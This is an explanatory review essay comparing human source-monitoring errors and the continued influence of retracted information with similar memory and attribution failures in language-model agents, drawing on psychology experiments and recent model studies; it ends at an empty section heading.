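# Source monitoring errors and the continued influence of retracted information in people and language models

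## What is being compared: human memory and language model agents

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for working out where a remembered piece of information came from, such as a newspaper, a friend, a dream, or one's own reasoning. People do this all the time and often get it wrong. They also often keep reasoning from a claim after hearing it retracted, even when they can recall the retraction if asked. Language models and agents now make mistakes that look similar. A language model is a program that writes text after training on a very large body of text, and an agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, often with the means to save notes and consult them later. Decades of experiments on people have produced remedies for the human errors, but whether any of them will help an agent depends on what causes the errors in people and in agents.

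A person reads a series of reports from the investigation of a warehouse fire. The person first reads that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, and later that the closet was empty. When asked afterwards what caused the toxic fumes, the person says it was probably the paint. This scenario comes from a well-known experiment that Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted from earlier work by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow.

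Now suppose an insurance adjuster tells a software assistant that the closet held paint and gas cylinders, and the assistant saves a note. While summarizing the case, it saves a second note that the owner stored volatile materials carelessly. The next day the adjuster writes that the information was wrong, and the assistant corrects its note about the closet but not the one about the owner. A week later the adjuster asks for a plan for the remaining interviews, and the assistant lists the paint supplier first.

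Although the adjuster is invented, an experiment has shown the same failure. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, gave a supply-chain assistant information about made-up entities, some of it false, and let it save the conclusions it drew. They then corrected the false information. The assistant answered 90.7 percent of later questions correctly with its outdated conclusions still in memory, and 99.6 percent once the experimenters had removed them. Replacing those conclusions with an unrelated statement of the same form and length left accuracy at 99.1 percent, so the errors came from what the conclusions said, not from the extra text in memory. The loss of about nine points is modest, but it occurred even though the experimenters had already corrected the underlying information.

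### Names for the errors

A *source monitoring error* occurs when someone attributes remembered information to the wrong source. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell give examples ranging from telling a joke to the person who told it to you to mistaking a dream of abuse for a childhood event. *Reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what people produced themselves from what they perceived or were told.

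*Source amnesia* means remembering a fact but forgetting where, when or how one learned it. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient who could recall details of a story minutes after he had read it to her. She denied that he had read her anything and thought the details were an idea that had crossed her mind by chance. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) retells the case but uses the term more strictly, applying it only to people who recall something from an experiment and attribute it to guesswork or to an outside source such as a newspaper.

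A *retraction* is a statement that an earlier claim was wrong or unfounded and should no longer be used. The *continued influence effect* is greater reliance on a retracted claim than is found in people who never heard it. For example, paint is common in warehouses, so some readers will suggest it unprompted, and only mentions above that rate count as influence. The baseline for an agent is the same model doing the same task without the claim in its records.

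### Where an agent holds information

An agent holds information in its weights, its context and, if it has one, its memory store. Retracting a claim works differently in each.

The *weights* are the numbers fixed in training, which hold what a language model learned from its data. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts its training text better, and it does not store each fact as a separate entry. The model then uses the weights to compute every word of output. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that memory in this form acts without a retrieval step and is harder to inspect, edit or trace to particular observations than notes kept outside the model. To retract a claim from the weights, a developer has to train the model further or alter the numbers directly. A user can instead type a correction into a chat, but this leaves the weights unchanged and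 may not override the original claim.

The *context* is the text a language model can read while it writes its answer. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any document or note that the software has fetched. Writing to the context means adding text, usually at the end. The model reads the context through *attention*. For each new token (a word or part of a word), this mechanism assigns a weight to every earlier token and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights.

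A retraction adds a sentence to the context but leaves the retracted sentence in place, where attention can still draw on it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, contrast this with a logical procedure, which deletes the retracted premise and recomputes what follows from the rest. A language model has to identify which premise was retracted and then avoid using it. Any answer the model gave before the retraction is also in the context, and the internal states computed for that answer may carry information from the retracted premise.

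A *memory store* is an external database from which an agent fetches saved notes into its context. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe the usual cycle. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for notes with a related meaning and gives the model both the messages and the notes. The model then writes new notes, such as extracted facts, revised versions of older facts, and summaries. Later searches retrieve these notes, and the model uses them to write more. A summary, inference or profile entry that an agent wrote from earlier memories is a *derived memory*. In one run, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 derived memories.

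Commercial products work similarly. Anthropic's memory tool for developers gives its model Claude a directory of files. Claude checks the directory before starting a task and can create, read, update and delete files in it. Anthropic says that in its chat product, Claude saves information both on request and without prompting. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's saved memories separate from the chat history, and deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it.

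Retraction in a memory store can mean deleting the note, overwriting it, marking it as no longer valid, or adding a correction beside it. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) reports that when a new fact conflicts with an old one, the memory system Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old one, whereas Zep marks it as invalid, one entry at a time. Neither re-examines the facts that depended on it. Ameur and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to forget the message containing her door code. The message is deleted, but the code remains in an extracted fact, in the day's summary, and in a profile entry written from that summary a week later. Such copies are much easier to find with a *provenance record*, a stored link from a memory to the sources it was made from. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) argues that a stored answer can be corrected, rather than just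 deleted, only if the memory also kept the material needed to work it out again.

A model can also make mistakes when it rewrites its own notes. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that was in the kitchen with an empty metal pot, but whose notes placed it in a bathroom with an unknown substance in the pot. The next version of the notes corrected the room but kept the substance. A later version got the room wrong again.

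### Retracted, superseded, unsupported

"The agent used old information" can describe three quite different situations. The warehouse will do for all of them.

| Case | Earlier record | What arrives later | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted | The closet held paint. | The report was mistaken; the closet was empty. | The claim was never true, of any date. |
| Superseded | The closet holds paint. | The owner cleared the closet in March. | The claim is true up to March and false after it. |
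| Support withdrawn | The owner was careless, because the closet held paint. | The closet was empty, but the fire exits were blocked. | The reason has gone and the conclusion may stand. |

*Superseded information* was true when someone recorded it, but a newer value has since replaced it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who has given Seattle as home later talks about getting the utilities connected in a new Portland apartment. No one made a mistake, and no one said that the earlier statement no longer held. The change can be even less direct, as when a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg. *STALE* tests whether models notice such changes, and the best model evaluated in spring 2026 answered 55.2 percent of the test questions correctly.

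Superseded notes cause trouble in a store even when they were all accurate when written. *StaleBench* (2026) includes two notes about the cyclist Peter Sagan, naming two teams he rode for in succession. Both match the question of which team he rides for now about equally well. Across a set of similar real facts, search by similarity returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Dates on the notes would help with that question, but they do less for a retracted claim, which is wrong about the past too. The old Sagan note is still the right answer to where he rode before, while the paint note is wrong even about the day before the fire.

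"Retracted" and "superseded" describe a claim, while *support withdrawn* describes a conclusion drawn from that claim. Park and colleagues built a small test of this difference. A model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the experimenters withdraw the priority. Ten openly available models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, all chose correctly before the withdrawal. When they answered directly afterwards, they were right 46.7 percent of the time where the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1 percent of the time where it should have changed. Writing a brief reason first raised the lower figure to 74.5 percent.

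This is the reverse of the continued influence effect, since the models dropped a conclusion they should have kept. If a test includes only cases where the answer should change, a model that switches its answer whenever the word "withdraw" appears will seem to revise very well. Cases where a conclusion survives are not rare. In the supply-chain experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the saved conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair.

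Experiments on people also blur the cases. Withdrawing a claim is different from asserting its opposite, which the warehouse correction does by stating that the closet was empty. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) adapted another standard scenario, in which a company is accused of dumping chemicals in a town's water. The retraction in that scenario states that no evidence incriminates the company and that it complied with all standards. A reader who still faintly suspects the company has made a smaller mistake, if it is a mistake at all, than a reader who blames the fumes on paint in an empty closet.

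### One error, several causes

The two warehouse stories are alike in their output, which repeats a claim after it has been corrected. Several processes could produce this result, and psychologists have not settled which one operates even in people. According to the *retrieval-failure account*, people recall the old claim but not its retraction. According to the *model-updating account*, the problem occurs earlier. Readers build a *situation model*, a mental representation of the event that includes inferences about its causes, and do not fully revise it when they read the retraction. Both accounts predict that people will mention the paint. Hey and colleagues point out that both can also explain why a more credible retractor weakens the effect, so they varied *when* readers learned about the retractor's credibility to separate the two accounts.

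Two groups can fail at the same rate but in different ways. Schacter and colleagues compared patients with severe memory disorders to healthy people who recalled about as many facts. When the patients recalled a fact, nearly 40 percent of the time they did not recollect that either of the two experimenters had told it to them. Healthy participants rarely made that mistake, but they often forgot which experimenter had told them the fact. A score that counted only wrong sources would not have distinguished these two kinds of error.

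An agent's error can have additional causes. The assistant that schedules the paint supplier may have fetched the old note without the correction, which would resemble retrieval failure. It may have had both in its context and used the old note. It may have fetched the note about the careless owner, which nobody ever corrected, or it may have learned in training that warehouse fires tend to involve paint. Better search would help if the correction was never fetched, but not if the model read it and ignored it.

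The field's vocabulary makes agent memory look more like human memory than it is. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), cognitive psychology's division into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory has become the default way to classify what agents store. Another survey, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), holds that agent memory "closely parallels" what neuroscience finds in people. The taxonomy is a reasonable way to sort contents, since agents keep records of both events and general facts, but it does little to explain how errors arise. Johnson and Mitchell hold that a human memory typically comes without a tag giving its source, so a person has to infer the source from the memory's features. A database, however, can record the author and date of every note. When an agent with such records misattributes a note, the cause may be software that never showed them to the model.

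People and models also differ in their access to the original words. Johnson and Seifert told their participants not to turn back and reread earlier messages, so anyone who blamed the paint was working from memory. A model with both reports in its context can use the exact wording of each while it answers. If it still gives the paint as the cause, loss of the correction cannot explain the answer. Researchers can check this for an agent by reading the log of what was in its context, but they have no such log for a person.

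## How people work out where a memory came from

In their 1993 review article *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the *source monitoring framework*, which explains how people infer a memory's source from its features. According to the framework, people weigh perceptual detail, the time and place of the event, the emotion that went with it, and traces of the thinking that produced the content. For example, someone who wonders whether they took their medication this morning or only thought about taking it may recall the taste of the pill or the kitchen they were standing in, or only telling themselves not to forget.

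The framework grew out of earlier work on reality monitoring. Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place than memories of imagined events, which tend to contain more traces of the mental work of imagining. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake an unusually vivid imagined event for something they saw.

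*And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two experiments by Johnson's group that support this. In one, people saw each picture two, five or eight times and imagined it two, five or eight times. When they later estimated how often they had seen each picture, good visualizers were worse than poor ones at separating seeing from imagining. In the other, people imagined words in their own voice or another person's, and then had to decide which words that person had really spoken. They did better if they had imagined the words in their own voice. In both experiments, people were more confused when the imagined event was more like a perceived one, so the errors did not simply reflect poor memory.

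People can judge a memory's source quickly, from an overall impression such as how vivid or familiar it feels, or slowly, by searching for further memories and reasoning about what is plausible. For example, someone might realize that a friend cannot have told them the news because the friend was abroad that week. Most everyday judgements are quick, and they are often right, but a quick judgement can be wrong when a longer search would have found the correct source.

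### Keeping the fact and losing the source

Patients with severe memory disorders may find nothing even when they search their memory for longer. Schacter and colleagues tested eight such patients, whose conditions included early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and took turns asking questions about invented facts, such as what job Bob Hope's father had. Whoever asked the question supplied the answer ("fireman"). Because the facts were invented, the patients could not have learned them anywhere else. The same question came up again after one or four others, and patients who answered correctly had to say how they knew.

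The patients recalled 36 percent of the answers after one intervening question and 24 percent after four, for a total of 76 correct answers. They credited 28 of these to the right experimenter and 18 to the wrong one. For the other 30, they named neither. Usually they said they had guessed or worked out the answer, but in about a third of these cases they made up a source. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper.

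The newspaper was a reasonable inference, since that is where people usually learn facts about film stars. The patients also answered ten questions about real, well-known facts, such as what Al Capone did. They got every answer right and said they had learned the facts from school, television and similar sources. They apparently still knew where such knowledge normally comes from, but they had no memory of hearing the invented facts a minute or two earlier.

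Weak memory for the facts was not enough to produce this pattern of errors. The healthy comparison group were students tested a week after hearing 54 invented facts. They recalled only 31 percent, about as many as the patients had, but rarely made these errors.

### Not stopping to check

Healthy people can misjudge a source that they could have recalled. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had students read aloud a list of names, including Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them that none of the people were famous. The students then judged whether each name on a second list was famous. This list mixed names from the first list with new names, some of unknown people and some of moderately famous people, such as the runner Roger Bannister. A student who remembered seeing a name on the first list could be certain that it was not famous.

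Students tested immediately judged 12 percent of the names they had read once to be famous, compared with 21 percent of the new unknown names. They were evidently using their memory of the list to rule names out. Students tested a day later showed the reverse pattern, judging 16 percent of the names they had read once to be famous but only 8 percent of the new ones. The rise from 12 to 16 percent looks small partly because the students who waited a day were more cautious about calling any name famous. They were no more likely to call a name famous if they had read it four times than if it was new, presumably because they still remembered where they had read it.

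In Jacoby and colleagues' explanation of the result, reading a name once makes it easier to process the next time, and people experience this ease as familiarity. The familiarity fades more slowly than the memory of the list, so a day later the name still seems familiar but people are less able to remember reading it there. Because the question is about fame, they attribute the familiarity to fame.

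A second experiment showed that forgetting was only part of the cause. Jacoby and colleagues used a longer first list, took only a few of the test names from it, and tested everyone immediately. Students who judged only fame called 38 percent of the old unknown names famous and 32 percent of the new ones. Students who also had to say, after each judgement, whether the name had been on the first list called 20 percent of the old unknown names famous and 23 percent of the new ones. The extra question made them more cautious in general, since their errors on new names fell too, but it also removed the extra errors on old names. Those extra errors had amounted to only about one name per person. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that using a memory and recollecting its source are separate acts, and that people often don't recollect the source unless prompted.

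People also find it hard to discount familiarity when told to. In a third experiment, half of the names on the first list were famous, so having read a name was no clue to whether it was famous. Jacoby and colleagues explained this to the students and told them to ignore any memory of the list. The students still called 32 percent of the unknown names from the list famous, compared with 23 percent of the unknown names they had not read. For famous names, the figures were 74 and 63 percent. To correct for the effect, a student would have needed to know how familiar each name would have felt without the earlier reading.

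Research on persuasion has found a similar pattern, the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that comes with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source, becomes more persuasive over time. Researchers long struggled to produce an outright increase in persuasion, and by 1974 two of them were asking whether to give up on the effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis of many studies, found that persuasion did increase over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger in people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and in those who learned of the reason for distrust after the message.

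The original explanation was that the message and its source become disconnected in memory. In early work, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss noticed that people whose attitudes had shifted could often still name the source. This fits the idea that people think about what was said without considering who said it. However, an unreliable source only gives people a reason to doubt a claim, while a retraction informs them that it is wrong.

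### Asking witnesses for the source

If people make source errors because they do not check where a memory came from, asking them about the source should help. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 on the *misinformation effect*, in which something people hear or read after an event turns up in their reports of the event itself. In one of several earlier experiments showing the effect, Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn. The film had no barn, but a week later these people were more likely than the others to say they had seen one. Loftus's early explanation was that the new information had overwritten the old. If so, changing the question could not recover the original memory.

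Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a text about it, which for some people mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Half of the participants then took a yes-or-no test of whether each object had been in the picture. The others had to say whether they remembered each object from the picture, the text, both or neither. Nuest reports that the misleading text produced errors on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test.

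People who answered yes may have been going along with the text while knowing that they had only read about the object. The instructions for the source test may also have alerted people that some objects came from the text alone. Lindsay and Johnson therefore repeated the experiment with a yes-or-no test that asked what people remembered *seeing* and a source test without the hint. The results were the same.

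The participants had evidently kept enough information to tell the picture from the text, but the yes-or-no question did not lead them to use it. This makes it unlikely that the text completely overwrote the original memory, although it may have damaged it. Both experiments tested people soon after they read the misleading text, when its origin was still easy to recall. Nuest repeated the second experiment for a master's thesis with a delay of a week, and asking about the source still prevented the effect. He also found that good visualizers remembered the picture better but were more easily misled, perhaps because they turned what they read into images.

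### Separating memory from guessing

These experiments count how often people name the right source, but a person who has forgotten the source can still guess correctly. In *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, Batchelder and Riefer (1990) developed a family of models to estimate memory and guessing separately. These models treat each answer as the result of a sequence of hidden steps. Each step has a probability, which researchers estimate from how often people give each possible answer.

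In a typical experiment, people study some items from source A and some from source B. They then see these items mixed with new ones and label each "A", "B" or "new". For an item that came from source A, the probability of the correct answer is

P(says A) = Dd + D(1−d)a + (1−D)bg

| Letter | Probability that the person ... | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| D | recognizes the item as one they studied | 0.8 |
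| d | remembers its source, if they recognize it | 0.5 |
| a | guesses A, if they recognize the item but do not remember its source | 0.5 |
| b | guesses that they studied the item, if they do not recognize it | 0.25 |
| g | guesses A, if they have guessed that they studied it | 0.5 |

The person can arrive at the right answer in three ways. They may recognize the item and remember its source, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They may recognize it, not remember the source and guess A, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Or they may fail to recognize it but guess both that they studied it and that it came from A, with probability 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025. The total is 0.625. In the last two cases, the person could instead guess B, which is wrong, with probability 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. The remaining 0.15 is the probability that they don't recognize the item and call it new.

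This person says "A" or "B" for 85 percent of the items from source A, and about 74 percent of those answers are right. A researcher who looked only at that score would think that the person remembered the source of nearly three quarters of the items they recognized. The person actually remembered the source of half of them and got the other correct answers by guessing.

Guessing can even hide a complete absence of source memory. Suppose that someone remembers no sources (d = 0) but says "A" nine times out of ten when they recognize an item (a = 0.9). With the other values unchanged, they label 74.5 percent of the items from source A correctly, more than the person who remembers half of the sources. Their lack of source memory shows only in the items from source B, of which they label 10.5 percent correctly.

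A milder bias is easier to miss. If people remember both sources equally well (d = 0.5) but lean towards A when unsure (a = 0.7), they get 70.5 percent of A items right and 54.5 percent of B items, so they seem to remember source A better. In *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder (1994) argued that such biases had confounded research on two well-known effects: that people remember what they generated themselves better than what others gave them, and pictures better than words. They ran two new experiments, using a model that measured memory and bias separately, and showed more clearly what source memory contributes to each effect.

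The new items on the test make the separation possible. Nobody can remember the source of an item they never studied, so any source people give for one must be a guess. A widely used later version, the two-high-threshold model, adds a probability that people recognize a new item as new. In *Modeling Latency Processes in Source Monitoring*, Tanyas extends this model to response times in order to estimate how quickly the hidden steps happen.

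These models assume that a person either remembers the source or guesses. *Signal-detection* models assume instead that the evidence for one source or the other varies in strength. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compares the two in five experiments that varied people's bias, and concludes that both are valid ways to measure source memory. Correcting for guessing therefore seems to matter more than which of the two models is used.

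Even a good estimate of d does not show whether a person has lost the source from memory or merely cannot retrieve it. The usual test presents each item without any cue to its source. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, added a second test that presents the source again, which should make stored information about it easier to retrieve.

### Whose idea was it?

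Unconscious plagiarism is a source monitoring error in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Jacoby and colleagues point out that it resembles false fame. Someone absorbed in a problem may not stop to ask where a useful idea came from, and if it came to mind easily, it may feel like their own. Joshua Landau and Richard Marsh had people alternate between solving word puzzles and copying material from an experimenter, and the participants later often confused the two.

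Chatbots create many more opportunities for this error. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. The participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they could paste in its text and delete parts of it, but not type their own. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and answered the same question about the wording.

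| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When an idea came from the chatbot but participants had put it into words themselves, they identified the source of the idea correctly 37.7 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so people tended to claim these ideas as their own. This is probably because the test showed only the finished sentence, not the short idea behind it. More than half of the participants said they had used writing style as a clue, and someone who recognized their own style could easily infer that the idea was theirs too. The same inference would give the right answer whenever the idea and the wording had the same source, and people did well in those cases.

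People rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for the chatbot ideas that they had written up themselves, and their ratings were hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a two-high-threshold model, which estimated source memory at only 0.39 for ideas that people recognized, compared with 0.62 for sentences. People named the right source for 65.8 percent of the ideas overall, but someone who remembered the source of 39 percent and guessed at random for the rest would already get about 70 percent right. When they did not remember, people tended slightly to guess that ideas were their own and that sentences were the AI's. These estimates are averages, and the model did not capture how answers varied from one item to another, probably because some sentences made their origin more obvious than others.

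The experiment had no condition in which people worked with another person, so it doesn't show whether people find it harder to tell their own contributions from a chatbot's than from a human partner's. The results do suggest that people will often be wrong when a journal or a court asks them, months later, which parts of a document they wrote with AI. A log made during the work would let them look up the answer instead of inferring it. HaLLMark, a writing tool that Zindulka and colleagues discuss, keeps such a log of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions.

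## How language models tell whose words are whose

People who keep a log as they work don't have to infer later who wrote what, and a language model has something similar during a conversation. Before a chat reaches the model, software arranges the messages in a fixed format, the *chat template*, and starts each one with a *role marker*, a few tokens that identify its source. The usual sources are the system (the developer's instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) and tools such as a search engine. The model can use these markers again for every word it writes, whereas human memory stores no such labels.

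The marker helps only if the model connects it with the words that follow, which may run to thousands of tokens. A message's style and its position in the conversation also suggest who is speaking, because users and assistants write differently and normally take turns.

### What models do with role markers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the marker from the other clues in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* by presenting each of 150 short, neutral descriptions as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that only the marker and its formatting differed. They then compared the numbers each model computed internally while reading the three versions. In 13 of 25 openly available models, the assistant version differed clearly from the other two. In the other 12, it differed from the user and system versions no more than those differed from each other.

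The researchers also asked the models who had written the message. Seven models attributed assistant messages to themselves, meaning that they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for these than for the others. All seven were among the 13 with a distinct internal representation. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. The researchers had written all the descriptions, so the models were relying on a label rather than recognizing their own writing.

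Li and colleagues then edited the internal representation in six of these models. When they gave an assistant message the values that the same text had as a user message, the models answered "you" at most 7 percent of the time. The opposite edit made the models claim user messages as their own more often, though in some cases only slightly. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits had not stopped them from reading it. These results are good evidence that the models use the representation to answer questions about a message's source.

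Small software details can matter. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to each assistant message. Removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning first. A message's position also mattered for some models. For example, Gemma-4-31B recognized an assistant message that replied to a user's request, but not one that opened the conversation.

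Models also keep track of who mentioned what. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing people. One part of the model's internal state represented the people mentioned earlier by whoever was currently speaking, whether that was the user or the assistant. The model therefore had no fixed place for the people each party had mentioned.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that when a text's style conflicts with its label in the template, models' internal representation of who is speaking can follow the style more than the label. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions, whose style gave no clue to their source. In ordinary conversation, then, a model has a label that people lack but still infers the source partly from features of the text, as people do.

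### Supplied or self-generated?

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of reality monitoring from research on people. They gave a model either a pair of related words to copy or only the first word and a blank to fill. The model then had to label the second word as supplied or self-generated and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. They tested six open models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters (two versions of each), Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and the larger Llama 4.

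The model did the task in three arrangements. In the first, it completed the pair, rated how related the words were, judged the source and gave its confidence in one reply. In the second, it did these four steps over four turns. In the third, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before it was asked about any sources. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from.

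In the first two arrangements, every model identified all of its own words correctly, but accuracy for supplied words ranged from 48 to 100 percent. Some of these errors began as copying errors. When the whole task took place in one reply, the smaller Gemma model failed to copy the supplied word 63 percent of the time, and if it wrote a different word instead, it had some reason to label that word as its own. Whenever it copied correctly, it also named the source correctly. Over four turns it copied much better, but it named the source correctly for only 53.5 percent of the words it had copied correctly. A perfect score for self-generated words therefore didn't show that a model could tell the sources apart, since it might also attribute about half of the supplied words to itself.

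The delay reversed the pattern. Across all six models, accuracy was 66.4 percent for supplied words and 47.6 percent for self-generated ones. In half of the runs, the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and this feedback removed the difference:

| Third arrangement | Supplied words correct | Self-generated words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
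| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

On average, feedback did not make the models better at telling the sources apart. Guessing would score 50 percent. Without feedback, the models answered "supplied" for 76 percent of the supplied words but also for 62 percent of their own, so they scored well on supplied words mostly because they favored that answer. Ranjan and colleagues corrected for this bias with signal detection rather than a multinomial model and found that, without feedback, most of the models were close to chance.

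The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 3.3 distinguished the sources well after the delay, and feedback on the shorter list made it slightly better. With that feedback, however, it was more confident overall when it was wrong than when it was right. This came from a difference in confidence between supplied words and its own words, since for supplied words alone, its confidence had become a better guide to accuracy. With the same feedback, the smaller Gemma model tended to attribute both kinds of words to the wrong source. Across all six models, confidence after the delay was almost unrelated to accuracy. It was 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Feedback also led the models to make more copying errors.

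### The same bias as in people

People err in the same direction as the models did without feedback. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, showed or played 45 people well-known word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for them to imagine. When tested with the first word, people more often mistook a word they had imagined for one they had perceived than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember coming up with a word, so when they don't, they conclude that they saw or heard it.

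The reason the models did this is less clear. Ranjan and colleagues see their result as consistent with the source monitoring framework, in which perceived events leave more sensory detail than imagined ones. But a word in a text prompt has no more sensory detail than a word the model generates. The earlier pairs were also still in the conversation during the test. To answer correctly, a model had to find the right pair and check whether the user's message contained a second word or a blank. The role marker on the model's own reply didn't help, because the model had written the second word there in both cases.

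The models may therefore have failed to look up information that was still in their context, or some of that information may no longer have been there. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs could have dropped out if a conversation exceeded that limit. A log of exactly what the model received at each question would show whether this happened.

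Related words also affect people and models differently. People are more likely to mistake a word they thought of for one they perceived when it came to mind easily because it is closely related to the cue. The models were very slightly more accurate about the source when the words were more related. This difference makes it less likely that the bias people and models share has the same cause in both, although Ranjan and colleagues did not test them side by side.

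The six models come from two families, and none is newer than spring 2025, so current models may do much better. Ranjan and colleagues used a single task with isolated words, always chose each model's most probable output, and did not examine the models' internal workings. Their results show that a model that does well on an immediate test may not do well later in a conversation, but they are poor evidence of how often a current agent confuses its own words with a user's.

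### When a conversation becomes a note

Role markers are attached to messages, so they can disappear when an agent summarizes a conversation. Suppose the assistant in the warehouse case saves the adjuster's report and its own inference in a single note: "Closet held paint. Owner careless with storage." When the software retrieves the note a week later, it puts the whole note under one marker, perhaps the one for tool output. That marker correctly identifies the memory store as the source of the text, but it does not show that the first claim came from the adjuster and the second from the assistant.

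The assistant could have kept the adjuster's claim separate from its own suspicion by writing "the adjuster reports" and "I suspect", or the software could have recorded a source for each claim. Without either, the model has to infer who said what, much as a person would, but with fewer clues. Even the adjuster's style is gone, because the assistant put both claims into its own words. Later rewriting can remove any remaining attribution.

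Errors become more likely when a store contains notes about several people. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put 13,435 facts from ten conversations into one store and asked questions about speakers who shared a name with someone in another conversation. For 54.3 percent of these questions, the text given to the model included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by the speaker's conversation partner reduced this to 30.1 percent without losing relevant facts. A name and a conversation partner together still do not uniquely identify a speaker.

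*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a memory system for group conversations that keeps the original words, linked to their source, alongside the notes the model derives from them. The design depends on speakers already being identified, and people who use several names remain a problem.

In a recording, a model may have only the voices to identify who is speaking. *VoxMem* (2026) tested 15 models that take audio as input and found that they recalled what people had said far better than who had said it. When they got the speaker wrong, they had usually recalled the content but attributed it to the wrong person, which is a source monitoring error in the ordinary sense.

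### A model's own text returning as evidence

A model can also encounter its own text as if someone else had written it, such as when a website publishes an article the model wrote and the model later finds it in a search. Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns*, using four models and 12 facts, each paired with a false alternative. In each round, two writers running on the same model each wrote an article from a packet of short texts in which the false version outnumbered the correct one six to two. From the third round, one group of writers also received the previous round's two articles, under generic titles that did not reveal who had written them. The other group instead received outside material, most of which gave the false version.

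By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the group that reread its own work, compared with 85 of 96 in the other group, but fewer articles endorsed it (14 compared with 22). The writers increasingly presented the claim as something other people were saying. For example, one fact was that a NASA briefing had taken place in Washington, and the false version placed it in Houston. All eight final articles from the writers who reread their own work mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. A later writer who reads in such an article that "most community posts" name Houston still receives the full false claim, and the article is now one of those posts.

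The overall increase was only seven articles, six of which came from Kimi-K2.6. The false claim was also already so common in the other group that it had little room to rise.

Liu then tested whether the false details in the returned articles were responsible by replacing them with vague phrases such as "in one location". This made almost no difference. In two runs, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 and 36 of 48 articles when the details were left in, and in 36 of 48 both times when they were removed. The writers could still get "Houston" from the rest of the packet. Removing the detail might help much more when an agent's only record of an error is its own old note. Nobody had retracted the false claims, so the experiment measured how disputed claims persist, not the continued influence effect.

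### How much the apparent source matters

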